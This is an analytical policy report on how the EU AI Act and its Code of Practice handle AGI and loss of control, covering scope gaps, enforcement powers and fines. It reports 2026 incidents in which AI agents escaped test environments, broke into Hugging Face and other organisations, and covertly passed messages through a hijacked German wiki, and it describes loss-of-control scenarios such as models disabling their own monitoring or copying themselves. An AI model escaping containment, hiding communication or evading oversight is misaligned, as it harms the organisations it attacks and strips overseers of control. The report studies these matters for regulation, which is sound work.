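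Article 3 poses a difficulty because it depends on somebody supplying the model. A company could argue in the Court of Justice that it supplies the product but keeps the model, and that neither a recital nor a guideline can change the wording of an article. The Commission might still win, because the court considers a law's purpose and the recital is unusually clear about systemic risk.

Whether the Act applies can also depend on where the AGI is used. A company can put an AI system into service by using it itself, but only if it does so in the EU. Under Recital 97, a company's model counts as being on the market once the company has built it into its own system and put that system into service. The Act would therefore cover an AGI used in a Paris office more clearly than the same AGI used in San Francisco.

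The AI Act would probably not apply to a firm outside Europe that used an AGI only to trade shares with its own money. The firm would have no customers, and it would be hard to show that its trades affected anyone's rights in the recital's sense.

A developer can also deliberately keep its model out of Europe. The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the EU market (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company brings the model in as part of its own product, the Commission would normally hold the second company responsible. This protects European customers from an unregulated product, but it doesn't address an AGI that causes harm in Europe without anyone offering it there.

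### Research before release

Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities". Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before release, and models that exist solely for scientific research. On a literal reading, an AGI in a laboratory would be outside the Act until its developer sold it, even if it escaped human control during training.

The best argument against this reading is the duty to notify. Article 52 covers a company that knows its model *will* cross the threshold, and according to recital 112, companies can know this before training is complete. If development were completely exempt, that duty would have very little effect. The European Commission also considers that a model's life begins at the start of its main training run and that developers must assess systemic risks throughout that life. Its later explanation, *The Commissions’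 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, confirms that companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

A company could argue that Article 52 would still have some use without this reading, because the duty to look ahead would apply to a model already on sale that approaches the threshold through further training. That is possible, but it fits badly with the recital, which plainly concerns planning new models.

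The Commission's reading is the stronger one for a company that intends to sell its model. But a company that has no such plan, or that trains an AGI, becomes alarmed and locks it away, never becomes a provider, even on that reading. The Act may still apply in one limited case, when the company tests its model outside the laboratory, because Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A developer that let an experimental AGI act on the open internet could have trouble claiming it was still doing exempt research.

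### Armies and intelligence services

The Act's military and national security exclusion applies only to AI used exclusively for those purposes. An AGI that served both an army and ordinary businesses would therefore still be covered for its civilian uses, and its developer would have the usual duties for the model.

It is less clear whether the Act would apply to an AGI sold only to a defence ministry. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, while the research exemptions mention both systems and models. A lawyer could argue that this difference is deliberate, and that a company selling a general-purpose model to an army has placed it on the market like any other supplier. The argument is unlikely to succeed, because a court would probably hesitate to exempt an army's AI system while letting the EU regulate the model inside it.

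Even that argument would fail if a government built the AGI itself. A public authority is a provider under Article 3 only if it supplies the model commercially, so a state that trained an AGI for its own intelligence service would not be one.

### Agents built from several models

An AGI would probably work as an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, with little human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but do not necessarily fall into the "high-risk" category, which carries the heaviest duties for AI systems. When a general-purpose model powers the agent, the model's provider has separate duties.

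The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, takes a similar view. She said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The AI Office was still assessing the new risks that agents pose.

A general-purpose AI system is one that uses a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. High-risk status depends mostly on the intended use, such as screening job applicants. A company could sell an AGI agent as a general assistant and exclude all high-risk uses in the instructions. A customer who then used it to screen applicants would normally take on the provider's duties for that use. This arrangement suits a narrow product that somebody misuses, but it is weak protection against an agent that could do almost any office job. The danger of such an agent comes from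 its general ability, which only the rules on models address directly.

Those rules apply the compute threshold to each model separately. Suppose a start-up builds an agent from three models by different companies, each trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but none of them crosses the threshold. The start-up does not become a model provider either, because connecting existing models takes no training. The Commission's guidelines would normally treat it as a provider only if it modified one of the models using more than a third of that model's original training compute, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

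The AI Act's rules on systemic risk could still apply to an AGI made of several models. If one company makes all the parts, the European Commission treats everything it develops from the same main training run as a single model. The training compute of ten specialised versions of one model would be added together, but that of models from separate training runs would not. The Commission could also designate one of the models as posing systemic risk because of what it can do as part of an agent. Annex XIII lists autonomy and access to tools among the criteria for designation, and Burden and colleagues recommend looking at the components around a model when judging how general it is.

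In practice, the most capable agents will probably contain at least one model above the threshold, since the best models of 2025 had reached 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. That model's developer would have to consider the risks of its use in agents. But the developer may know very little about what a start-up has built with the model, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen this lack of shared information.

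They also think the Act wrongly assumes that an AI's risks stay fairly stable after release. This criticism is fair for many of the Act's rules on AI systems, but it is weaker for the most advanced models, whose developers must keep assessing systemic risks for as long as the model is in use.

The July amendments closed a smaller gap, which let a developer put its agent under a different supervisor by moving it to a subsidiary. The AI Office alone now supervises most agents that run on their developer's own model or on a model made by another company in the same group.

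### Would a legal definition of AGI help?

Suppose the EU added a definition of AGI to the Act and gave every AGI the duties that now apply to models with systemic risk. Most of the difficult cases would stay exactly where they are:

| Case | Do the systemic risk rules apply now? | Would the definition change this? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI sold in the EU, trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
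| AGI sold in the EU, trained with less | In practice, only after designation | Yes, if regulators had a test for it |
| AGI used only inside a company that sells products in the EU | Probably, on the Commission's reading | No |
| AGI still in development | Yes, on the Commission's reading, if the company plans to sell it | No |
| AGI built by a government for its army | No | No |
| Agent built from several smaller models | Only if the Commission designates one of them | Only if the definition covered systems |

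The AI Act can cover an AGI once it is on the market without using the concept of AGI. A definition would mainly help with a model efficient enough to fall below the Act's compute threshold, and only if regulators had a reliable test for AGI. A good enough test of high-impact capabilities would achieve the same result under the current Article 51, without requiring agreement on what AGI means.

The present wording also has an advantage over a definition of AGI, because it compares a model with its competitors and does not depend on whether a company claims to have built AGI. Companies have commercial reasons to announce AGI early, and they would have legal reasons to deny it if the label brought new duties.

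The AI Act would still not cover some cases, depending on whether anyone supplies the model in the EU and for what purpose. To cover them, lawmakers would have to regulate the development or use of powerful models even if no one sells them. National security would still be largely outside the EU's powers.

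## What must developers do about loss of control, and can the EU enforce it?

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk that humans lose control of them, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine a company that fails to do this, or to take its model off the EU market. By early December it had asked many questions but had fined no one and announced no formal case. AI agents had broken into several outside organisations that year, and the Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

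### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act applies only to models with systemic risk, which mostly means those that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Their providers have the same documentation and copyright duties as everyone else. In addition, under the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, they must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
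- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, sale or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"

A final duty is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The article does not mention loss of control, which comes in only through the term "systemic risk". But the European Commission clearly reads the term as including it, since its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes loss of control as one of the large-scale harms that these providers must address.

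Article 55 also sets no maximum level of risk and no deadline in days for reporting an accident to the EU. A company relying on Article 55 alone would have to guess when a model is too dangerous to release and how soon to report an accident.

### From a named risk to a decision

The Code of Practice supplies most of the missing detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four systemic risks that every signatory to the safety and security chapter must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks their models might pose.

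Loss of control here means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Samwald and colleagues say this could happen if, for example, a model deceives people, copies itself or resists changes to its goals. The definition does not require the model to be an AGI. It is also broad enough to cover a model that people can shut down but cannot reliably direct.

A developer begins with a scenario, such as a model copying itself to an outside server to avoid a shutdown. The developer gathers evidence from research and from tests of the model, then estimates how likely and how severe the scenario would be. It compares the result with "risk tiers", levels of danger it has defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level.

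A company must add a safety margin to its test results, because the testers may not have got the best out of the model and the safeguards may fail. The company chooses the size of that margin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its next tier begins when a model can disable its own monitoring in 50% of tests, and its new model does so in 35%. With a 20-point margin, the result counts as 55%, so the company must treat the tier as reached and apply the safeguards it planned for it. With a 10-point margin, the result counts as 45%, and the company can carry on as before.

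Signatories commit to developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and reassess it, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it. On paper this is stricter than a rule about sales, because it also covers development and use.

The weakness is that the company defines the tiers, runs many of the tests and judges the result. Outside evaluators are supposed to help with this. Virkkunen told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 requires only testing and doesn't mention outside experts. The requirement to use them comes from the code, which allows exceptions.

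The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. These include five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### The duty to forecast

Measure 1.1 of the code is the closest EU rules come to requiring an AGI timeline. Each signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

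For example, a company whose best model is at tier 2 for loss of control might estimate a 30% chance of a tier 3 model by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Unlike von der Leyen's forecast about human reasoning, this one would come with a test, because the company must already have defined tier 3 in measurable terms.

The forecast would still be a poor substitute for an AGI timeline, because it covers only the company's own models and only abilities that bear on a particular danger. A model could reach a tier for biological weapons while being very bad at ordinary office work. Since companies define their own tiers, two developers who agree about the pace of progress could give the EU dates several years apart, just as Anna and Boris did with AGI. A developer that wanted to seem unhurried could set its next tier a long way off.

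The AI Office could learn more by checking many forecasts together. Suppose five companies each put the chance of crossing their next tier within a year at 10% for each of the four risks. If those 20 forecasts were accurate, about two crossings should occur. If eight occurred, the companies probably underestimated their progress. The evidence would be weaker than it looks, because one advance in training could push several companies over several tiers at once.

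Outsiders may never be able to do this check. Signatories give their full safety frameworks to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The signatories discussed the forecasting duty in March 2026. At their fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use after a model's release could complement earlier tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

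### Who signed the code, and who did not

The code had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the commitments on loss of control, and not the chapters on copyright and transparency. Meta did not sign the code.

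Meta still has to comply with *Article 55*. The article requires providers that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such providers compare their own measures with the code and explain the differences. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

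Refusing to sign is therefore less convenient for a company but leaves it more freedom. Meta could argue that its own safety procedures satisfy the law without the kind of forecast described in Measure 1.1, because Article 55 does not require one. For the same reason, a signatory that submitted a careless forecast would break its commitment under the code, but would not automatically break the Act.

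### What the Commission can do to a company

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now request information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled.

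The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of:

€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million

Above that, the percentage applies. A company can incur the same fine for ignoring a request for information or giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

A fine of 3% of turnover may be too small to change a large developer's behaviour. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €1.5 billion. If holding back a model for more safety work would cost it €3 billion in lost sales, and it cared only about money, it would prefer even the maximum fine. Losing the EU market would cost it up to €10 billion a year, more than six times the maximum fine.

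Market restrictions are therefore the stronger threat, but they would also deprive European businesses of a product they use, and the Commission wants those businesses to adopt AI faster. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out another problem in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A company can announce that it has shut down the offending model and is using another one, but the new model may come from the same laboratory with the same habits.

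### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers in August 2026, when it issued requests for information. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he is a lawyer who represents model providers in their dealings with the office.

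One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. According to Mondaq, the other set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

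These were sensible opening questions, but by then two developers had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations. The AI Office did not ask specifically about those incidents until later in the autumn.

### What the EU learned about the 2026 incidents, and when

In July more than 700 OpenAI agents, running on two of the company's models, escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in internal software, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests. A testing partner had set up the environment wrongly, so the model had real internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

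The Hugging Face hack is the clearer example of loss of control under the code's definition, because the agents defeated a barrier meant to contain them. Claude attacked real computers partly because people had connected it to them by mistake. That looks more like a failure of testing than of control over the model, although the three organisations were still broken into. Both incidents happened during the kind of testing that Article 55 encourages, so developers can create a danger while measuring it.

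Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them privately about these incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two other OpenAI incidents went much worse for the Commission.

| Incident | How it became public | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May (OpenAI) | Outside researchers published it in September | No formal report by 18 September |
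| German wiki, spring (OpenAI) | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | A report, but the date is undisclosed and one account denies it |
| Hugging Face, July (OpenAI) | OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in July | Advance notice and an incident report |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Advance notice |

RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software, stopped accepting new users for four days in mid-May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said its agents used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. The researchers who revealed the incident thought the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw, which OpenAI could not confirm.

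A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests on this basis that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be. That interpretation is at least arguable if OpenAI's account is correct, but much harder to defend if the researchers' account is, because a regulator would want to know about an attempted attack on a registry that many programmers rely on.

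In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language site for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the incident. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report. The confirmation is better evidence because it comes from a named spokesperson. Regnier would not give the date of the report, which matters because OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

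Nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki stole anything or did measurable damage, so the incident fits neither of the two reporting deadlines that The Next Web describes in the code. That is a strange result for a rule about loss of control, because thousands of unauthorised messages between agents are a useful warning before anyone has been hurt. A duty to report every escape from a test environment, with or without damage, would have been easier to apply.

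The problem extended beyond these two companies. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Virkkunen later said in Lisbon that other developers had also had incidents, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

### The Commission's response

On 31 July the officials said they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally. In early September the Commission warned developers to take reporting seriously. Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the remedies a company planned.

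What came next is somewhat unclear. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the hacks, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. But Virkkunen's comments at the time, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, match the general questions from August. In November she told ECO and other journalists that the office had sent more specific questions about the incidents on 6 November. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe.

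If her account is complete, the specific questions came 14 weeks after officials first discussed the hacks in public. The office had been in contact with both companies throughout, but in November the Commission was still asking for a fact as basic as the number of incidents.

The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

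### Did the duties apply during testing?

OpenAI may have a defence. It said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it had never released. It is disputed whether the Act applies to unreleased models, including an AGI that stays in the laboratory.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules leave a gap because they do not apply to research, testing or development, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

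The Commission rejects the lawmakers' claim and repeated to Soares its view that the duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including training. Regnier said the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control "that affects the EU's internal market".

Article 55 helps the Commission because it covers risks that may stem from a model's "development". A company would reply that this means only the development of models it goes on to sell. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission could get around this argument. Two models powered the agents, and OpenAI's statement concerned the one chiefly responsible. If the other was already on sale in Europe, Article 55 applied to it. Article 55 could also cover the research model if it came from the same main training run as a released one, since the Commission treats everything a company develops from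 one such run as a single model.

Regnier's condition may be harder to meet. Hugging Face is an American platform, and the Commission has not publicly identified a European organisation that the agents harmed. This probably explains why it asked the companies which incidents had occurred in Europe. The Commission could also argue that an attack on a platform with many European users affects the EU market wherever the company is based. That argument seems reasonable but stretches the condition.

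The companies could also argue that a fine would punish them retroactively, because the hacks took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine breaches of duties that already applied. A failure to report is different, because it continues until the company reports. If RubyGems was a serious incident, OpenAI was still in breach in September, so this could be the Commission's easiest case to win, even though the hack of Hugging Face was much worse.

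### Is the AI Office too small?

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Virkkunen gave a total of more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit, in a written answer reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The New Indian Express later put the total at around 125.

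According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts for the "new enforcement team" of that summer, and they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), however, wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. If the Commission gets the posts and assigns all of them to compliance and safety, those two teams would grow from 72 people to 110.

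Critics think this is far too few. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Benifei also doubts that the staff can match the risks, and has called for more money, technical expertise and political backing. Access to models is also a problem. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, and an EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again.

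The Commission responds that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and already force companies to hand over information. Virkkunen has said most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. The office can also call on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic offered access to Mythos.

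These resources mostly help the AI Office understand a model or an incident it already knows about. In the wiki case, nobody at the office knew where to look, and 38 more officials would probably not have found a dormant German website either. The office's new whistleblower tool might have helped more had it existed earlier, since OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the public did. More staff would help most with the next step, checking hundreds of pages of a company's answers against its logs.

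The critics also worry about whether the Commission will dare to use its powers. Before August, a group of researchers and campaigners sent an open letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking them to use those powers fully over models with systemic risk. The signatories included several members of the European Parliament and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director also signed. Bengio had chaired one of the groups that wrote the code. The letter linked the credibility of the whole system to the use of penalties "in appropriate circumstances".

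The EU has political reasons for caution. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic are American too, and von der Leyen wants their cooperation in talks on the pace of AI development.

Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, thought the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. Six months from 2 August is early February 2027, so the proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expect would fall just inside that period. The sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If it fined the companies on that basis and they appealed, the EU's courts would have to decide whether Article 55 covers a model that nobody has put on sale.

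## Should the prospect of AGI shape European regulation?

A small chance of a very large loss can justify a rule if the rule imposes little burden and reduces the loss. The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models probably meet this test regardless of when one expects AGI, because they also address dangers that exist now. It is harder to say how much the EU should prepare for models nobody has built yet. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed slowing the development of frontier AI, a few weeks after a law that lightened the AI Act took effect.

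### The case for acting early

Glenn argued in 2023 that work on a treaty has to begin before AGI is certain, because treaties take so long to make. In September 2026, after company leaders had told her it was time to slow down, von der Leyen said that if the people developing the technology were clear, "then we should be too".

The case for letting the prospect of AGI shape regulation depends on whether the harm could be undone. The EU usually regulates products by correcting mistakes, so if a toaster catches fire, an authority recalls it and the maker compensates the owners. Nobody could recall an AI that had copied itself to computers around the world. If the first serious failure might be irreversible, lawmakers can't wait until it happens to decide what the rules should be.

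AI also advances faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later. METR's recent measurements suggest that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 1,000-fold in 40 months. The trend may well not last, and it describes software tasks better than office work. But even the Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, took about eight months from proposal to adoption, long enough for two doublings at that rate.

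This is a good argument for acting early, but it gives little help in choosing what to do. Someone who fears an irreversible disaster could want a treaty, a ban on certain experiments, or a requirement to build in an off-switch, and some of these might do nothing or make matters worse. The argument also needs some estimate of how likely the disaster is, since people can imagine any number of disasters.

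### The charge of distraction

Shrishak and Birhane think officials should stop talking about AGI altogether. They argue that the Commission has built company leaders' speculation into its policies, such as the plan for AI gigafactories, at citizens' expense. Their other examples are an "AI first" policy, under which organisations consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions, and the Commission's in-house chatbot. The chatbot runs on existing cloud contracts, for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024.

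They also point to the environmental harm. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2024, and around Dublin they used 48% in 2023. Ireland's environmental agency has warned that the country is not on track to meet its 2030 emissions targets.

These costs are real, but the prospect of AGI explains only some of them. An office chatbot has little to do with AGI, and Ireland's data centres mostly run ordinary internet services. Even for the gigafactories, the Commission gave several reasons besides AGI. The criticism is strongest where officials use AGI to justify spending they could not justify otherwise. It would be easy to test by asking them to justify each project without mentioning AGI.

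The complaint that talk of AGI distracts from discrimination and privacy is harder to assess. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the protections that campaigners on these issues had fought for. About 40 organisations signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter* against it, including the AI Accountability Lab, which Birhane leads. But lawmakers attributed the delay to missing technical standards and the burden on companies, not to AGI. If something pushed discrimination down the agenda, it was probably concern about competitiveness.

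Developers gain from talk of AGI when it attracts investors or public subsidies. They gain much less when it leads to tests, incident reports and fines, although a large company may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The developers' interest is therefore a good reason to distrust AGI as an argument for subsidies, but a weaker reason to distrust it as an argument for supervising them.

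Shrishak and Birhane criticise Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, for claiming without evidence that machines now surpass human intelligence. By September 2026, Wildberger wanted an international body to oversee AI safety. Believing in very powerful AI can lead the same person both to promote the technology and to want it controlled, so critics need to examine the policy as well as the belief.

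### Rules that follow measured capabilities

Most of the AI Act's provisions on advanced models fit neither view. They tie a developer's duties to what its models can do, so they don't depend on a prediction of when AGI will arrive. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, defended this approach in an interview with the Finnish broadcaster Yle, saying she wanted models "continuously assessed and monitored, including after they enter the market" (Cakirtekin 2026, reporting for the Anadolu news agency).

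In October she said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI that escapes human control, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The main advantage of this approach is that people with opposite views on AGI can support the same rule. Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards once a model can disable its own monitoring. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 will think the rule urgent, while someone who expects it in 2080 will think it rarely applies and will lose little by accepting it.

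But measurements come late. Scientists need time to build tests, companies need time to add safeguards, and METR's tasks became too easy within about a year of being expanded. A regulator who waits for a clear result might get it only after the dangerous model exists. The remedy is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. How far below depends on how quickly AI will improve, so regulators still need forecasts, but a wrong forecast would mistime the trigger rather than produce the wrong law.

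Choosing what to measure also involves a forecast. The Code of Practice lists loss of control among its four risks because its drafters thought such a failure possible. If they had waited for a disaster before listing it, nobody would have been collecting the evidence when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026.

### A break-even illustration

The following numbers are invented and show only how the disagreement works. Suppose a rule costs society 1 unit, and that it would avert 20% of a loss of 100 units, or 20 units. If *p* is the chance that the loss would occur without the rule, the rule breaks even when:

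20 × *p* = 1, so *p* = 5%

Now suppose the rule also brings 0.5 units of benefit with present models, for instance by preventing some cyberattacks. It then breaks even when:

20 × *p* + 0.5 = 1, so *p* = 2.5%

Without its present benefits, the rule would be worthwhile if the chance of the loss were at least 5%. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If only AGI could cause the loss, the rule would therefore be worthwhile if AGI had at least a one-in-eight chance of causing it (0.05 / 0.40 = 12.5%). With the present benefits, a one-in-sixteen chance would be enough. A less capable model could also cause a large loss, which would make the rule easier to justify.

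The table changes one input at a time, starting from the version without present benefits.

| Input | Starting value | Who would change it | New value | New break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | 100 units | People who fear human extinction | 1,000 units | 0.5% |
| Share of the loss averted | 20% | People who doubt that the EU can influence foreign developers | 5% | 20% |
| Cost of the rule | 1 unit | Companies that complain about paperwork | 3 units | 15% |
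| Benefit with present models | 0 units | Supporters of rules based on capabilities | 1 unit | 0% |

The last row explains much of the appeal of rules based on capabilities. If a rule's benefits outweigh its burdens with the models people use today, its supporters don't need to assume any probability of disaster. Requiring developers to report serious incidents may well meet that test. A ban on training models above a certain size would not, because it would impose heavy burdens now for benefits almost entirely in the future.

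Shrishak and Birhane could accept every number in the first calculation and still object that it only compares the rule with doing nothing. Suppose officials could spend the same 1 unit on policing discriminatory hiring software, with a certain benefit of 1.5 units. The rule aimed at AGI would then have to bring 1.5 units to match it. Since the rule's present benefit is 0.5 units, the chance of the loss would have to be 5%, twice as high as before. This is the most convincing form of the distraction argument, and answering it requires evidence about what officials would otherwise have done with the money.

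The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. Take the rule without present benefits and a 10% chance of the loss. Acting now is worth:

0.10 × 20 − 1 = 1 unit

Suppose that a test next year will reveal whether the danger is real. A regulator who waits would pay for the rule only if it was needed, so waiting is worth:

0.10 × (20 − 1) = 1.9 units

Waiting is therefore much better if the rule would still work when adopted next year. If the chance of it coming in time is only 50%, waiting is worth 0.95 units, slightly less than acting now. The two are equal at about 53%. So supporters of early action and of measured rules disagree less about the probability of disaster than about whether there will be a warning and whether governments could use it in time.

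The reasoning fails altogether if someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, because any chance above zero then justifies any cost. It would support a ban on AI research and a crash programme to build a safe AI first equally well. A rule can also increase the danger it addresses. If the rule above pushed some development to careless companies and added 5 units to the expected damage of a disaster, it would avert 15 units instead of 20, and the break-even chance would rise to 6.7%.

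Rights also complicate this calculation, because European law does not let a government allow discrimination against some people to free up money for protecting everyone else from a remote catastrophe. Adding the two harms into one total ignores who would suffer each. Nobody should expect the sums to settle the matter, but they are still useful for showing which number a person would have to change to reach the opposite conclusion.

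### The change of tone in 2026

European officials spoke about these dangers much more openly after the summer's incidents. In the Yle interview on 25 August, Virkkunen said the EU considered loss of human control one of the most serious security risks. She added that she wasn't afraid of it, but that the EU had to keep planning for it.

On 11 September she went further, telling a conference in Dublin on children's online safety that there was a real need for global rules on AI, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. She pointed out that the EU's legal duties on loss of control have no worldwide equivalent. Her claim in October that Europe has enough tools is consistent with this only if the danger comes from models that companies sell in Europe. An AI that escaped from a laboratory elsewhere could attack European hospitals, however good the EU's rules were.

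Wildberger's proposed body would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, El Balad reports from his interview with Politico. The comparison is only partly helpful, because inspectors can count and seal nuclear material, which is scarce and hard to make, while a thief can copy a trained model like any other file. An AI inspectorate would probably have to watch large data centres instead, which are easier to find. Glenn had also judged such an agency inadequate in 2023.

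Regina Doherty, an Irish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in writing whether it would propose an international protocol for incidents involving advanced AI, and whether it would try to put the subject on the agenda of the G7, the G20 and the OECD. No answer appears to be public. Later that month, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. This is close to part of what Doherty had asked for, but it does not include the EU.

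In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen said that models in development would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them. She also warned about models that help build better versions of themselves, and treated the agents that had escaped their test environments as a first sign of what might follow, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

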